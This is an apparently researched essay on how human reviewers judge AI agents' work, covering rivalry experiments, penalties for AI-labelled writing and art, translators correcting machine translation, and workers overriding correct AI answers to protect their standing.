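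Reviewing an AI agent's work involves both facts and judgements. A reviewer can check whether an invoice carries the right order number, and one who deliberately misreports it is plainly lying. The reviewer must also judge whether the agent's memo explains a discrepancy clearly enough. If rivalry distorts reviews of AI as it does reviews of people, the effect should appear mostly in these judgements, where a firm will find it hardest to prove.

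### Emotion and strategy

Carpenter and colleagues roughly estimate that 47% of the marking down was emotional and 53% was strategic. Students deducted 2.03 envelopes when their ratings affected the prize and 0.95 when they had no financial reason to deduct any. The researchers treat the 0.95 as an emotional response to competition.

The calculation assumes that the two effects add together, so that competition provokes the same emotional deduction whether or not the ratings matter. The deduction could be larger when they matter, if students felt more hostile knowing that their rivals could cheat them, or smaller, if students who had already marked a rival down for money had no urge to go further. The calculation also treats the carrier's rating as the neutral point. If the neutral point were instead the students' slightly generous ratings under the piece rate, the emotional share would be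 59%.

Nobody measured the students' emotions either. Carpenter and colleagues infer them from the lack of a financial motive and from how deductions for quality changed with a rival's lead. The deductions kept growing with the lead when peer ratings counted, but levelled off once the rival was ahead when ratings didn't count. This is reasonable support for a less calculated reaction, but students in a contest might also have become stricter about quality without any ill feeling.

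Garcia, Song and Tesser (2010), in *Tainted recommendations*, proposed that people who excel at something avoid recommending others who might surpass them at it, a motive that has more to do with standing than with money. They called this the social comparison bias. Jarrett (2010), in *The Social Comparison Bias*, describes their three studies. In the first, 29 undergraduates imagined being a law professor who had to recommend one of two candidates for a post. Those who imagined having many publications of mixed quality tended to prefer the candidate with fewer, better ones, while those who imagined having a few excellent publications tended to prefer the candidate with more publications of lower quality.

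The second study involved a real choice. Forty undergraduates took verbal and mathematical tests, received false results, and then chose a teammate for a task that involved throwing a tennis ball. Students who believed they had excelled at mathematics tended to choose someone weak at mathematics and strong verbally, and those who believed they had excelled verbally tended to do the opposite. Neither skill helps with throwing a tennis ball, so Garcia and colleagues doubt that the students were trying to build a balanced team. The students may still have chosen this way out of habit, since choosing people with different strengths is usually sensible.

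In the third study, 55 university employees imagined a company job with either high pay or a lot of decision-making power, and tended to recommend that a new recruit get the other benefit. They also said their own benefit would matter most to their self-esteem. The evidence isn't strong, because the samples are small and two of the three studies used imagined jobs, but it suggests that people can be selective about whom they hold back. A controller known for spotting bad budgets might welcome an agent that copies figures from invoices but oppose one that also spots bad budgets. This would fit Tang's finding, mentioned earlier, that careful employees react worse to AI than their colleagues.

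### Harsher marks and less accurate marks

A reviewer who deducts the same amount from everyone changes only her severity, and a firm that knew about the habit could add the marks back. Deducting more from better work does more damage, because sound work then looks more like flawed work and she discriminates less well between the two. When their ratings affected the prize, the students in the envelope experiment deducted most from the rivals who were furthest ahead.

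Among the vegetable packers, peers and the expert ranked the workers differently in about 30% to 40% of groups, so some prizes went to the wrong person. Rivalry probably doesn't explain all of this, because honest people also disagree about how well someone has packed a basket. Dugar and Kamei had no comparison group of peers who rated each other with nothing at stake.

*Peer review and competition in the art exhibition game* (Balietti, Goldstone and Helbing, 2016) used a task in which quality was almost entirely a matter of taste. One of the researchers describes the experiment in The Conversation article *Here's how competition makes peer review more unfair*. The 144 participants drew images on a computer, submitted them to one of several exhibitions and scored three images by others from 0 to 10 in each round. The exhibitions displayed high-scoring images and paid the people who had drawn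 them. In one condition each displayed image earned a fixed reward, while in the competitive condition the successful artists had to share the reward. Reviewers didn't know whose image they were judging, but they knew whether it was competing for the same exhibition as their own.

Some reviewers deliberately gave direct competitors low scores, and competition also reduced agreement between reviewers. Another 620 people with no stake in the game rated the images online. By their ratings, exhibitions with competition rejected many more good images, while those without it accepted more poor ones. Harsher scoring alone would produce this pattern. But the lower agreement suggests that reviewers also became worse at telling good images from poor ones, because an image's score depended partly on whether its reviewer was competing against its creator. Competition also made the images more varied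 and innovative over time.

Other researchers have used simulations to work out how much harm self-interested reviewers could do. In Thurner and Hanel (2010), *Peer-review in a world with rational scientists*, 1,000 simulated scientists write papers whose quality averages 100, and review each other's work. Two referees judge each paper, and a coin toss settles any disagreement. An honest referee accepts a paper if it is at least as good as the average recently accepted paper. A self-interested referee rejects any paper better than her own usual work, and accepts anything from 90 up to that level.

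In this model, the average quality of accepted papers rises above 120 when all referees are honest. If 10% of the referees are self-interested, it falls by about 10 points, almost one standard deviation of the submitted papers' quality. Adding 10% of careless referees, who decide at random, does about as much damage. Asking referees to apply a higher standard makes things worse when some are self-interested, because only the honest ones comply. They accept fewer good papers, while the self-interested referees keep accepting mediocre ones.

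The effect is so large partly because honest referees in Thurner and Hanel's model compare each paper with those that have recently passed. The bar rises until very few papers pass, and a small number of mediocre papers can then pull the average down a long way. Feliciani, Luo and colleagues (2019) reviewed 44 modelling papers in *A scoping review of simulation models of peer review* and reported that selfish and inaccurate referees consistently lowered quality in simulations based on this model. In one replication, however, selfish referees did less harm under some conditions, or even a little good. Only six of the 44 papers compared any of their predictions with real data. The simulations can show what would happen if reviewers rejected work better than their own, but not how many reviewers do so.

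If some reviewers of AI followed this rule, the harm would increase as the AI improved. They would reject most of the good work from a system that usually outperforms them, and accept its mediocre drafts. Telling all reviewers to be stricter with AI would not fix this, because it would mainly change how already honest reviewers behave.

### Evaluators who felt passed over

A reviewer can also be unfair to someone who isn't a rival. Abraham, Botelho and Carter (2025), in *(Not) Getting What You Deserve*, studied how people evaluate others after receiving less or more recognition than they deserved (summarised in Columbia Business School's *Pay it Forward*, 2025). The first study used a private online platform where investment professionals rate each other's recommendations. The platform's staff highlighted a random selection of the recommendations with five-star ratings. Professionals whose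 five-star recommendations the staff had passed over then rated their peers significantly lower than they had before.

In an online experiment, several hundred participants took a short aptitude test and learned whether they had received "elite" recognition. They then scored another person's test and decided whether to recommend that person for the same recognition. Among high performers, 44% of those who had received the recognition they deserved recommended the other person, compared with 27% of those who hadn't. Among low performers, the figures were 59% for those who had received undeserved recognition and 26% for those who had correctly received none.

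The passed-over high performers may have been applying a strict standard rather than acting out of bitterness. Someone who does well but receives no award could reasonably conclude that the bar is very high and hold others to it. In a third study, which helps to test this explanation, Abraham and colleagues told participants more precisely how to identify elite performance. This reduced the excess generosity of over-recognised evaluators by 17% but had no effect on the under-recognised ones. In the earlier experiment, people who thought the awards were unfair were also much more likely to withhold a recommendation. A sense of injustice therefore seems a better explanation than confusion about the standard, although the link with perceived unfairness is only a correlation.

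Of these studies, this one comes closest to studying resentment, and the people who lost out hadn't caused it. The investment platform's staff had overlooked the professionals, whose peers had given them five stars. A clerk whom managers have passed over for promotion might similarly take out his resentment on an AI agent's drafts, even if he has nothing against the agent. But the experiments concerned awards for good work, and a reviewer who withholds praise won't necessarily reject sound invoices, let alone miss a wrong one.

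### Whether people treat an AI as a rival

None of these experiments included an AI, and the effect could be weaker with one. Unlike a fellow student or vegetable packer, an AI can't win a $25 prize, doesn't belong to the reviewer's circle of peers, and won't take revenge for a low mark. But some of these differences also remove reasons to treat a rival fairly.

A student had a strategic reason to mark down the best envelope stuffer because that person's success would have cost her $25. She would have had the same reason if the best stuffer had been a machine that wanted nothing. A reviewer has no such motive if nothing the reviewer wants depends on how well the agent performs. Many reviewers may be in this position, and if so, we can learn little about them from the prize experiments.

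The emotional part is less likely to carry over to AI. The social comparison bias depends on people comparing themselves with whoever they are judging, and Granulo and colleagues found that losing a job to a robot hurts people's sense of worth less than losing it to another person. If people don't compare themselves with an AI, they have less reason to protect their self-esteem from it. However, people can mark down rivals they don't know. The reviewers in the art game saw only anonymous images, and the vegetable packers identified each other's baskets by number. But both groups knew that a person had done the work, which may be enough to prompt a comparison.

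The lack of retaliation may remove only some of the reasons for unfair ratings. Students in the envelope experiment marked their rivals down even though the ratings were anonymous, so they weren't retaliating against a particular person. But some may have done it pre-emptively, because they expected their rivals to do the same. Students who expected the others to count their envelopes correctly undercounted their rivals' envelopes by about 0.9 less than students who didn't. A reviewer has no such reason to mark down an AI agent that never rates her.

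People also restrain their rivalry when a rival can reward or punish them. In *Cooperation between Referees and Authors Increases Peer Review Accuracy*, Leek and colleagues had small groups from a single research laboratory play an online game in which they solved problems and reviewed each other's solutions. The players cooperated significantly more when reviewers' behaviour was public, because others could reward them for reviewing. Riedl, Grad and Lettl (2024), in *Competition and Collaboration in Crowdsourcing Communities*, describe a similar tension in online contests, where members want to beat each other but also have collaborative reasons to judge their peers truthfully. A reviewer can't build up such goodwill with an AI agent, though she may still want to help the colleagues who depend on its work.

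Guilt may also restrain a reviewer less than it restrains a student in the laboratory. A student who takes two envelopes off a rival's total takes money from someone in the same room, while a reviewer who rejects a sound AI draft takes nothing from the agent and instead harms the firm or its customers, whom she may never meet. She might not think of the rejection as sabotage, and the laboratory evidence suggests that people do more damage when it isn't called that.

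Rivalry can make people produce less because they expect their peers to judge them unfairly. Students who knew that their peers' ratings counted made about 2.5 fewer envelopes than those judged only by the supervisor. Only 60% of them expected an accurate count, and these expectations statistically accounted for the fall in quality-adjusted output relative to the piece rate. The vegetable packers also tried to protect themselves. Given a choice between the smallest and the largest pay gap, 91% chose the smallest when peers judged, but none did when the expert judged. An AI agent probably wouldn't work more slowly because it expected unfair marks, but its developers might if they came to believe that reviewers would reject its drafts however good they were.

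The strategic part seems likely to carry over wherever a firm sets things up so that reviewers lose out when the AI succeeds. The emotional part is much more doubtful. Researchers could test both by repeating the envelope experiment with a machine's work in one of the eight boxes. In some groups, no student would receive the $25 if the machine won, while in others the best student would receive it regardless. If students marked the machine down only in the groups where its win would deny them the prize, strategy would be enough to explain it. If they did so in both kinds of group, they might be reacting emotionally, or they might just think that machines do poor work. The experimenters would need a piece-rate group to tell the difference.

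## Harsher judgement of work labelled as AI-made

Many experiments with AI labels use creative work, such as slogans, stories and pictures. Researchers randomly assign participants to see the same work labelled as AI-made or human-made, and some add a group that sees no label. This design measures source bias well, but it can't show whether resentment causes that bias.

### Slogans, stories and literary passages

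In *When AI Does the Work*, Nikolova, Milanova and Wang (2026) ran one of these experiments on nationally representative panels of 1,511 people in the United States and 2,117 in the Netherlands. Participants read that many people drink too little water, then rated three campaign slogans for creativity and persuasiveness on five-point scales. About half read that a marketing professional had written the slogans, and the rest read that AI-powered marketing software had written them.

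The AI label lowered both ratings by about 0.09 points, or 0.11 standard deviations, though the American results were not statistically significant on their own. The label lowered people's trust in the author's ability to write a creative or persuasive slogan by about 0.38 points, four times as much as it lowered the ratings. On average, people who doubted that AI could write a good slogan rated the slogans they were shown only slightly lower.

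At the end, participants could offer a slogan of their own. About 26% did so, and the AI label reduced this share by 3.4 percentage points, a relative drop of 13%. The drop was about 4.4 points in the Netherlands and only half a point in the United States. The researchers' summary, Brookings' *When people think AI did the creative work*, describes the effects in the two countries as similar, which is accurate only in that the difference could be due to chance.

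Writing a slogan also takes a different kind of effort from checking one, so someone who sees no point in adding a fourth slogan may still read the first three carefully. Abel and Johnson (2025), whose experiment Nikolova and colleagues describe, gave 654 Americans the same GPT-4 short story, labelled as written by either AI or a human. The AI label lowered ratings of the story's creativity and literary merit, but people spent as long reading it and would pay as much to read the ending. If reviewers behave the same way, an AI label could make them judge work more harshly without making them check it less carefully.

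*The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* reports 16 experiments with 27,491 participants, who rated creative writing lower when they believed that an AI had written it or helped to write it. The average reduction was 6.2%, according to the business school Michigan Ross. The same three researchers had earlier found no meaningful effect in *Art-ificial Intelligence* (Raj, Berg and Seamans, 2023). The later experiments may have been better able to detect a small penalty, or people may have become more hostile to AI writing.

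In *The Human-Authorship Halo*, Haverals and Martin (2026) asked people to choose between two passages instead of rating one. They used Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, a 1947 book that retells one trivial story about a bus passenger in 99 styles. For 30 of the styles, they had GPT-4 write its own version. Each of 556 people saw five pairs and picked the passage that better matched the named style. One group saw no labels, another saw true labels, and a third saw swapped labels. Thirteen AI models did the same task.

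| Judges | AI passage chosen, no labels | AI passage chosen, true labels | AI passage chosen, swapped labels | Swapped minus true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 556 people | 55.3% | 47.8% | 61.5% | 13.7 points |
| 13 AI models | 49.4% | 29.8% | 64.1% | 34.3 points |

People slightly preferred GPT-4's passages when they didn't know who had written them, but the preference disappeared when they knew. The 13.7-point gap overstates the effect of a true AI label because it compares readers who saw true labels with readers who saw false ones. Compared with the blind group, true labels lowered preference for the AI passages by 7.5 points, and false labels raised it by 6.2.

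Part of the gap may also reflect Queneau's reputation. The human label named him and his translator, so some readers may have deferred to a published author without being biased against AI. Haverals and Martin tested plainer labels, such as "AI-authored" and "Human-authored", but only on the AI models.

### Whether people mark AI down because they feel threatened

*Defending humankind* (Millet, Buehler and colleagues, 2023) makes the strongest claim that threat causes the penalty. In four experiments with 1,708 people, the researchers attributed the same music, paintings or posters to an AI or to a person. Participants considered the AI-labelled works less creative and felt less awe. The penalty was larger among people who believed more strongly that only humans can be creative. Millet and colleagues conclude that people devalue AI art to protect their belief that creativity is uniquely human.

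But they did not vary how threatened people felt, and the result has a simpler explanation. Someone who believes only humans can be creative should rate a picture as less creative on learning that an AI made it, even if the news doesn't upset her. Even if the participants felt threatened, the threat was to humanity's special place. This differs from the threat to a controller who may lose her reputation for spotting bad budgets, whether or not she has any views on human uniqueness.

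*The impact of exposure to generative AI art on aesthetic appreciation* (Malecki, Messingschlager and Appel, 2025) measured threat directly. The researchers divided 470 Americans into three groups. Two groups saw pictures made with the image generator Midjourney, labelled for one group as AI-made and for the other as the work of an invented artist named Mika J. Baker. The third group saw no picture. The AI label carried the usual penalty: average appreciation was 4.32 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.93 under the human label.

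All three groups then rated statements about AI as a threat, such as that it is causing job losses or challenging what it means to be human. Their answers hardly differed. The average for threats to jobs and livelihoods was 4.59 after AI-labelled art, 4.50 after human-labelled art and 4.55 after no art, and the averages for threats to human identity were just as close. The AI label therefore made people like the pictures less without making them feel noticeably more threatened, which counts against the idea that they liked the pictures less because they felt threatened. However, one picture may have been too little to make people feel threatened. Malecki and colleagues mention earlier research by Gabbiadini and colleagues in which text, music or art attributed to AI did increase people's sense of threat.

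Threat could still affect people's judgements if they already feel threatened by AI before they see the work. Among participants who saw AI-labelled art, those who considered AI more of a threat to jobs and livelihoods liked the picture less, with a correlation of −0.25. There was no such link among those who saw the human label. We would expect roughly this pattern if people who already feel threatened judge AI work more harshly because of it, so the study isn't entirely evidence against that explanation.

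But a correlation of −0.25 accounts for only about 6% of the variation in how much people liked the pictures. People who dislike AI for some other reason might agree that it destroys jobs and also dislike its art. Participants also rated the picture before they answered the questions about threat, so enjoying it may have eased their worries. Threat to human identity, which is closer to what Millet and colleagues had in mind, had no significant link with liking. The questions were about what AI does to people in general, and an illustrator who expects to lose her own commissions might react more strongly.

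If job insecurity caused the reaction to AI labels, people with jobs should react more than people without them. About half of the participants in the slogan experiment had jobs. The AI label's effects on how meaningful participants found the task and on whether they offered a slogan did not differ significantly between those with jobs and those without. This is a weak test, because the comparison left out the slogan ratings and most of the workers presumably didn't write slogans for a living.

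Several explanations of the penalty don't assume that people feel threatened by AI. In *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*, lower ratings were associated with a belief that AI-written work was less authentic. *Beauty Is Human* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) reviews other research in which people valued the effort behind a work, or the feelings and intentions of its maker. A person can hold these values without fearing or resenting AI.

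### AI judges with no job to lose

In Haverals and Martin's study, AI models' bias against AI-labelled writing was 2.5 times as large as people's, even though the models had no salaries, careers or reputations to protect. All 13 models were more biased than the human average. Their bias was about the same size whether the labels were plain or the AI label credited the passage to "an award-winning AI".

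A second experiment tested whether the models were reacting only to GPT-4's writing. Fourteen models judged passages written by all fourteen. They chose the AI passage 39.9% of the time when the labels were correct and 65.7% of the time when the labels were swapped. In about a third of the matched comparisons, swapping the labels alone changed the model's choice. The models' stated reasons often changed too. When the labels were correct, models praised the heavy phonetic spelling in the human version of a Cockney passage as a sign of authenticity. When the labels were swapped, one model called the same passage "nearly incomprehensible". The models gave these reasons after choosing, so the reasons may not reflect how the models chose.

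These results show that people can penalise AI-labelled work even when they have nothing to lose, which makes a penalty weaker evidence of resentment. How much a penalty tells us about a reviewer depends on how common it is among reviewers who aren't resentful. Suppose that 30 of 100 reviewers resent the AI, and that 27 of those 30 mark its work down. If only 7 of the other 70 do the same, 27 of the 34 harsh reviewers (79%) are resentful. If 42 of the other 70 do, only 27 of the 69 harsh reviewers (39%) are resentful. In the second case, harshness would still be slight evidence of resentment, but a manager who assumed that every harsh reviewer was resentful would be wrong about most of them.

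Haverals and Martin suggest that the AI models absorbed the bias in training, from human writing and from people's judgements of which answers they prefer. If some of those people felt threatened by AI, the models may be copying the effects of a threat that they don't face, so the experiment can't rule out threat as an origin of the bias. But people also pick up attitudes from what they read and hear. A reviewer whose own job is safe may still have learned to look down on AI writing from years of complaints that it is soulless.

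The models may also make similar choices to people through a different process. Their results show that a penalty can occur without threat, but not how often threat contributes to the penalties that people impose.

### Taste and mistakes

Creativity and literary merit are partly matters of taste, so nobody can say that a slogan rated 3 should have been rated 4. These experiments contain no flawed slogans to catch or sound ones to reject by mistake, so H and F have no meaning in them. A lower rating is also not necessarily unfair, since readers may value a poem partly because a person wrote it, though that would be an odd reason to value an invoice check.

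One of the passages in Haverals and Martin's experiment did contain plain mistakes. It was supposed to be a lipogram, a text that avoids a chosen letter, in this case "e". The English translation of Queneau never used the letter, while GPT-4's version used it nine times. The AI models chose GPT-4's version in 29% of runs when it was correctly labelled, but in 64% when it was labelled as human-written. People chose it less often under the human label (6 of 33) than under the correct one (12 of 31).

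The sample was so small that the difference may well be chance, but it gives no sign that people excused mistakes because a human had supposedly made them. This agrees loosely with the experiments on human rivals, in which people distorted ratings of quality more than counts. An AI label might have little effect on whether a reviewer notices a wrong order number but more on whether she finds a memo clear. The label could still affect how fully she corrects a mistake, as it did for the teachers studied by Goulas and colleagues.

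### Translators checking machine translation

Translators are a better test than members of the public because they correct machine output in their own trade, can recognise its mistakes, and may lose work to the same software. For *What's the Difference Between Professional Human and Machine Translation?* (2020), researchers had professional translators correct a mix of human and machine translation but told them that a machine had produced all of it. They did this partly to guard against bias, because earlier research had found that many translators feared "being replaced by a machine" and viewed its output more negatively. Several types of error were about as common in the human translations as in the machine ones. The study can't measure the effect of the label, since all the translators saw the same one.

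In *Do translator trainees trust machine translation?* (2019), Scansani, Bernardini and colleagues gave 47 trainee translators in Italy the same English translation of two university course descriptions, one in chemistry and one in pharmacy. They told 23 trainees that it was machine translation and 24 that a person had written it. A machine had produced the translation, and the researchers had adjusted it so that half of its 60 sentences were correct and half needed changes.

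The label had no significant effect on how much the trainees changed the sentences, and its effect did not differ significantly between correct and flawed sentences. Resentful reviewers might make needless changes to correct sentences under the machine label, and the trainees did change those sentences slightly more, making about 9.0 changes per 100 words compared with 7.3 under the human label. They made slightly fewer changes to flawed sentences under the machine label, 23.6 compared with 25.4. They worked at similar speeds under both labels.

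In one flawed sentence about chemical reactions, 58% of the trainees who saw the human label caught both mistakes, compared with 35% of those who saw the machine label. This pattern would be worrying if it held across the whole text, because a reviewer who changes more sound sentences and misses more flawed ones is worse at telling the two apart. However, Scansani and colleagues picked out this sentence because the amount of editing differed so much between the groups, and some such differences are bound to occur by chance among 60 sentences. All the trainees also considered machine translation useful or very useful, so few of them were likely to resent the software.

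Experienced translators behaved differently in an experiment by Daems and Macken (2020), who gave professionals human or machine translations to correct and misled some of them about the source. *Does the perceived source of a translation* (Li and Daems, 2025) reports that the professionals changed machine translations most, and improved them most, when they thought a person had written them. A simple account of resentment predicts the opposite, that translators would be more severe with text they believed was machine-made.

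The label may have changed what the translators thought their job was. In *Revision and post-editing*, the European Commission's Knowledge Centre on Translation and Interpretation uses "revision" for correcting human translations and "post-editing" for correcting machine ones. Post-editing can be light, which means making sure the text is basically accurate and understandable. A translator who normally polishes awkward sentences under a human label but leaves them alone under a machine label may be following this convention. An experimenter would have to give the same instructions under both labels to separate her attitude from her understanding of the task. Scansani and colleagues came close to this. They asked everyone for a text fit to publish, warned them not to over-edit, and found no significant difference.

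Li and Daems asked 16 student translators to guess whether a person or a machine had produced a text, then correct it. They weighted errors by seriousness and scored each student on the errors corrected minus any introduced, as a share of the total. On a human translation of a news text, the four students who recognised it as human averaged 0.20, and the four who thought it was machine translation averaged 0.04. On the machine-translated news text, the one student who believed a person had produced it also seemed to do better than the others. On a machine-translated literary text, scores were almost the same whichever source the students guessed. These groups are too small to support much of a conclusion.

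Guesses are also a poor substitute for randomly assigned labels, because people base their guesses on the work itself. In *AI translation of literary texts is "fine"* (2026), readers could not reliably tell machine translation from human translation, but in 28 of 30 comparisons they took the version they preferred for the human one. Chen, Zhu and Zheng found the same tendency among 9,152 people who looked at 50 unlabelled pictures. People were 22 percentage points more likely to think a picture was human-made if they had chosen it as a favourite. A reviewer who says that a bad draft must have come from the AI may have disliked the draft first and guessed its source afterwards.

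### Unfair penalties and reasonable expectations

Signal detection theory can show how much harsher a reviewer should be with AI drafts if they have contained more errors than human ones. Suppose that a share p of the drafts from a source are flawed, and that a missed error costs the firm k times as much as a needless rejection. The reviewer should reject a draft when the odds that it is flawed are higher than 1 to k. Under the assumptions introduced earlier, this puts her best cut-off at:

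c = (1/d') × ln[(1 − p) / (k × p)]

A hypothetical reviewer has the baseline d' of 2.12 and works at a firm where a missed error costs four times as much as a needless rejection. In her experience, 10% of human drafts and 30% of AI drafts contain an error, so her best cut-off is 0.38 for human drafts and −0.25 for AI drafts. If an experimenter gives her identical drafts under the two labels, she will reject about 21% of the sound drafts labelled as AI and 7% of those labelled as human. She will also catch about 91% of the flawed drafts labelled as AI and 75% of those labelled as human. The experimenter would record a large source bias, although the same cut-offs would minimise her firm's expected costs if the labels were informative.

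The penalty becomes unfair when the reviewer's expectation is wrong or when she penalises the work more than that expectation justifies. Expectations can easily go out of date, because a firm may replace its software several times while its reviewers remember the first version's mistakes. Reviewers can also disagree about which mistakes to expect. Some of Li and Daems's students took a wrongly translated term as evidence of machine translation, but one argued that a human must have translated it because machines get terminology right.

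Expecting good work can make reviewers too lenient. Slator's *Machine Translation Quality and Post Editing Speed Research* reports a study in which reviewers made no more changes to raw machine translations than to translations people had already corrected. Tamchyna, who discussed the findings with Slator, suspected that the reviewers expected the text to be correct by the time it reached them.

Expectations about AI are a less convincing excuse for marking down a slogan than for checking a long AI-made budget more closely. The participants could read each slogan in full, so knowing its source told them little more about how persuasive it was. A reviewer can't check every figure in a long budget, and knowing its source may help her decide where to look.

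An experimenter could separate hostility from a reasonable expectation of more errors by first showing reviewers that AI and human drafts contain the same share of errors, then paying them for each correct decision. A reviewer who was relying on past error rates should stop treating the labels differently once she believes the new figures. If she still rejects sound drafts more often when they are labelled as AI-made, and loses money by doing so, her expectations are a much less likely explanation. She might distrust the figures, so the experimenter would also have to ask how many errors she expects from each source.

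## Overruling correct AI answers to protect one's standing

A reviewer can override a correct AI answer to protect his standing, even if he doesn't dislike AI and thinks the answer is probably right. Suppose a firm keeps a clerk on the invoice desk to catch any mistakes its AI agent makes. If the clerk approves every packet, his manager may start to wonder why she needs him. An occasional override suggests that he has knowledge the agent lacks.

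### Why an override can look like skill

*Reputational Algorithm Aversion* (Weitzner, 2024) analyses this problem with game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people do. In its model, a worker forecasts which of two equally likely outcomes will happen, such as whether the firm's cash flow will rise or fall. The worker and his manager both see an algorithm's forecast. The worker also forms a private view, then either agrees with the algorithm or overrides it. Later, everyone learns the outcome.

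Half of the workers are skilled, meaning their private views are right more often than the algorithm, and the other half are right less often. Each worker knows which kind he is, but the manager doesn't. She can't see his private view and can only compare his forecast with the algorithm's and with the outcome. The worker wants her to believe he is skilled because his future pay depends on it.

Without an algorithm, the manager can judge a worker only by his accuracy, so every worker does best by reporting his honest view. With an algorithm, the firm wants skilled workers to follow their own views and unskilled workers to always agree with the algorithm. Weitzner proves that this arrangement can't last. If only skilled workers ever overrode the algorithm, a single override would prove that a worker was skilled, even if his forecast was wrong, so every unskilled worker would want to override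 it too.

In Weitzner's numerical example, unskilled workers are right 55% of the time, the algorithm 60% and skilled workers 62%. The table gives the probability the manager would assign to a worker being skilled after seeing the worker's forecast and the outcome.

| Situation | Override, right | Override, wrong | Agreement, right | Agreement, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unskilled workers never override | 100% | 100% | 38.3% | 27.5% |
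| Equilibrium | 53.4% | 46.2% | 52.7% | 45.3% |

In the equilibrium, nobody can improve his reputation by changing only his own behaviour. Skilled workers always follow their own views, and unskilled workers override just often enough to make an override a weak sign of skill. Among workers who turn out right, the manager thinks slightly better of those who overrode than of those who agreed, and the same is true among workers who turn out wrong. But when an unskilled worker disagrees with the algorithm, the algorithm is right 55% of the time, so he is more likely to be right if he goes along with it. These two effects cancel out, so he gains nothing on average by overriding. The manager's estimate of his chance of being skilled averages 49.4% either way. If all unskilled workers stopped overriding, though, an override would become a stronger sign of skill, and they would have a reason to start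 again.

To reach this balance in the example, unskilled workers must override the algorithm in 98.5% of disagreements. Let s, u and a be the accuracy of skilled workers, unskilled workers and the algorithm, and let q be the share of disagreements in which unskilled workers override. The average accuracy of the workers' forecasts is then:

accuracy = ½[s + qu + (1 − q)a]

The workers score 58.5% with the algorithm, the same as they would have scored without it, so the firm gains almost nothing by giving it to them. The algorithm alone would score 60%, and the workers would score 61% if they all used it efficiently.

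The example is extreme because the algorithm is barely better than an unskilled worker. Suppose instead that the algorithm is right 80% of the time and skilled workers 90%, with unskilled workers still at 55%. Under the same equations, unskilled workers override the algorithm in about 46% of disagreements, although they are right in only 23% of all disagreements. Average accuracy is 79.3%, which is still slightly worse than the algorithm alone and well below the 85% that efficient use would give.

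The model assumes that workers care only about their reputation, but real workers often also want to get the answer right. It also assumes that the manager believes some workers can beat the algorithm. If she knew that the agent outperformed everyone on the invoice desk, she would have no reason to see an override as a sign of skill. Weitzner adds that the problem should be small when a worker makes frequent decisions, because the firm soon learns how good he is. A clerk who checks hundreds of invoices a week may therefore have less reason to override the agent to look skilled than a treasurer who makes a few large forecasts a year.

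Weitzner cites research in which 90% of judges did worse than an algorithm when they overrode it. His model could explain this, but as he acknowledges, so could ordinary mistakes. Separating the two explanations requires an experiment that varies whether anyone can see the overrides.

### Relying less on AI when someone is watching

For an experiment in *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2026), Almog hired 450 freelancers in July 2025 through Upwork, an online marketplace for remote work, and paid each $10 to identify the objects in 50 blurred images. For each image, workers chose one of 16 categories, such as bear or bicycle, and then saw an AI's answer. If the two answers differed, they could keep their own or switch to the AI's. Almog told them that the AI was right 85% of the time.

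The workers also knew that 30% of them would be offered a second session at double the pay, and that a human-resources specialist's scores would guide the choice. For a third of the workers, the specialist saw only their final accuracy. For the rest, the specialist also saw how often they had switched to the AI's answer. Almog told all the workers what the specialist would see, and that the specialist was instructed to judge how accurate each worker would be if they repeated the task with the same help.

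| Measure | AI reliance hidden | AI reliance visible |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before seeing the AI's answer | 55.3% | 56.1% |
| Images on which workers switched to the AI's answer | 30.5% | 26.2% |
| Disagreements in which workers switched | 64.0% | 56.0% |
| Final accuracy | 79.1% | 76.4% |
| Workers who did better than the AI alone | 24.7% | 18.5% |

Workers whose reliance was visible switched less often, and their final accuracy was 2.7 percentage points lower. They spent about two seconds longer on their first answers, but those answers were not significantly more accurate. Since the specialist saw everyone's final accuracy, fear of blame for mistakes can't easily explain the difference between the groups.

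Workers could have relied less on the AI with little loss of accuracy if they had kept their own answers only when these were nearly as likely to be right as the AI's. To test whether they chose this carefully, Almog simulated randomly cancelling 14% of the switches to the AI's answer made by workers whose reliance was hidden. This cut the accuracy they gained from the AI from 23.8 points to 20.4, almost the same as the 20.3 points gained by workers whose reliance was visible. The extra overrides therefore reduced accuracy about as much as random ones would. In signal detection terms, visibility made workers stricter about accepting the AI's answers and probably worse at telling right ones from wrong ones.

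### What workers feared, and why reassurance failed

After the task, Almog asked the workers which of three qualities they wanted him to praise in public feedback that future employers would see. Among workers whose feedback wouldn't mention AI use, 57.3% chose effort, 30.8% chose skill and 11.9% chose confidence in their own judgement. Among those told that the feedback would also state whether they had used the AI more or less than average, 25.8% chose confidence, more than twice the share in the first group.

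Almog concludes that workers fear appearing to lack confidence in their own judgement. The shift supports this, although effort remained the most popular choice in both groups, at 48.7% in the second. The instructions may also have contributed to the shift, because Almog reminded the second group that heavy reliance on AI might worry future employers and that their chosen sentence could help address this. Some may have chosen the quality that sounded most like an answer to that worry. In a later questionnaire, returning workers did rank confidence as the most important quality to show in work with AI, but as the least important in general.

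Almog tried to reassure half of the workers whose reliance was visible by telling them that the specialist knew all the candidates had passed a careful screening and had good records on Upwork. He expected this to reduce their worry about how they looked, but it had no detectable effect. Compared with workers whose reliance was hidden, those who were reassured switched 4.6 points less often and those who were not switched 4.0 points less often. Accuracy fell by about the same amount in both groups.

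In the questionnaire, workers often said that the reassurance had raised the specialist's expectations and that they tried to meet them by using the AI less. The message also praised every candidate equally, and someone competing for a limited number of places gains little from hearing that her rivals are good too. A firm that tells all its reviewers they are valued might run into the same problem if everyone knows it will keep only some of them.

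The workers' fear matched how they judged each other. At the start of their second session, 93 returning workers scored 20 profiles of other workers from 0 to 100, and could earn more if the people they rated highly later did well. Each extra percentage point of accuracy added about one point to a profile's score, and each extra percentage point of switching to the AI's answer took off 0.36. Three switches therefore lowered a worker's score slightly more than one wrong answer did. The penalty would make sense if heavy users of the AI tended to do worse in the second session than their earlier accuracy suggested. Otherwise, it reduced the evaluators' own expected earnings.

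Even so, overriding the AI may have been a poor way for workers to protect their standing. If the specialist scored people as these workers did, switching 4.3 points less often would have raised a worker's score by about 1.5 points, but losing 2.7 points of accuracy would have lowered it by 2.7.

Almog's experiment isn't an exact test of Weitzner's model. The model assumes that some workers are better than the algorithm, but none of Almog's workers were more accurate than the AI before they saw its answers. A general wish not to look dependent on the AI therefore explains their behaviour better than an attempt to pass as one of the few workers who could outperform it.

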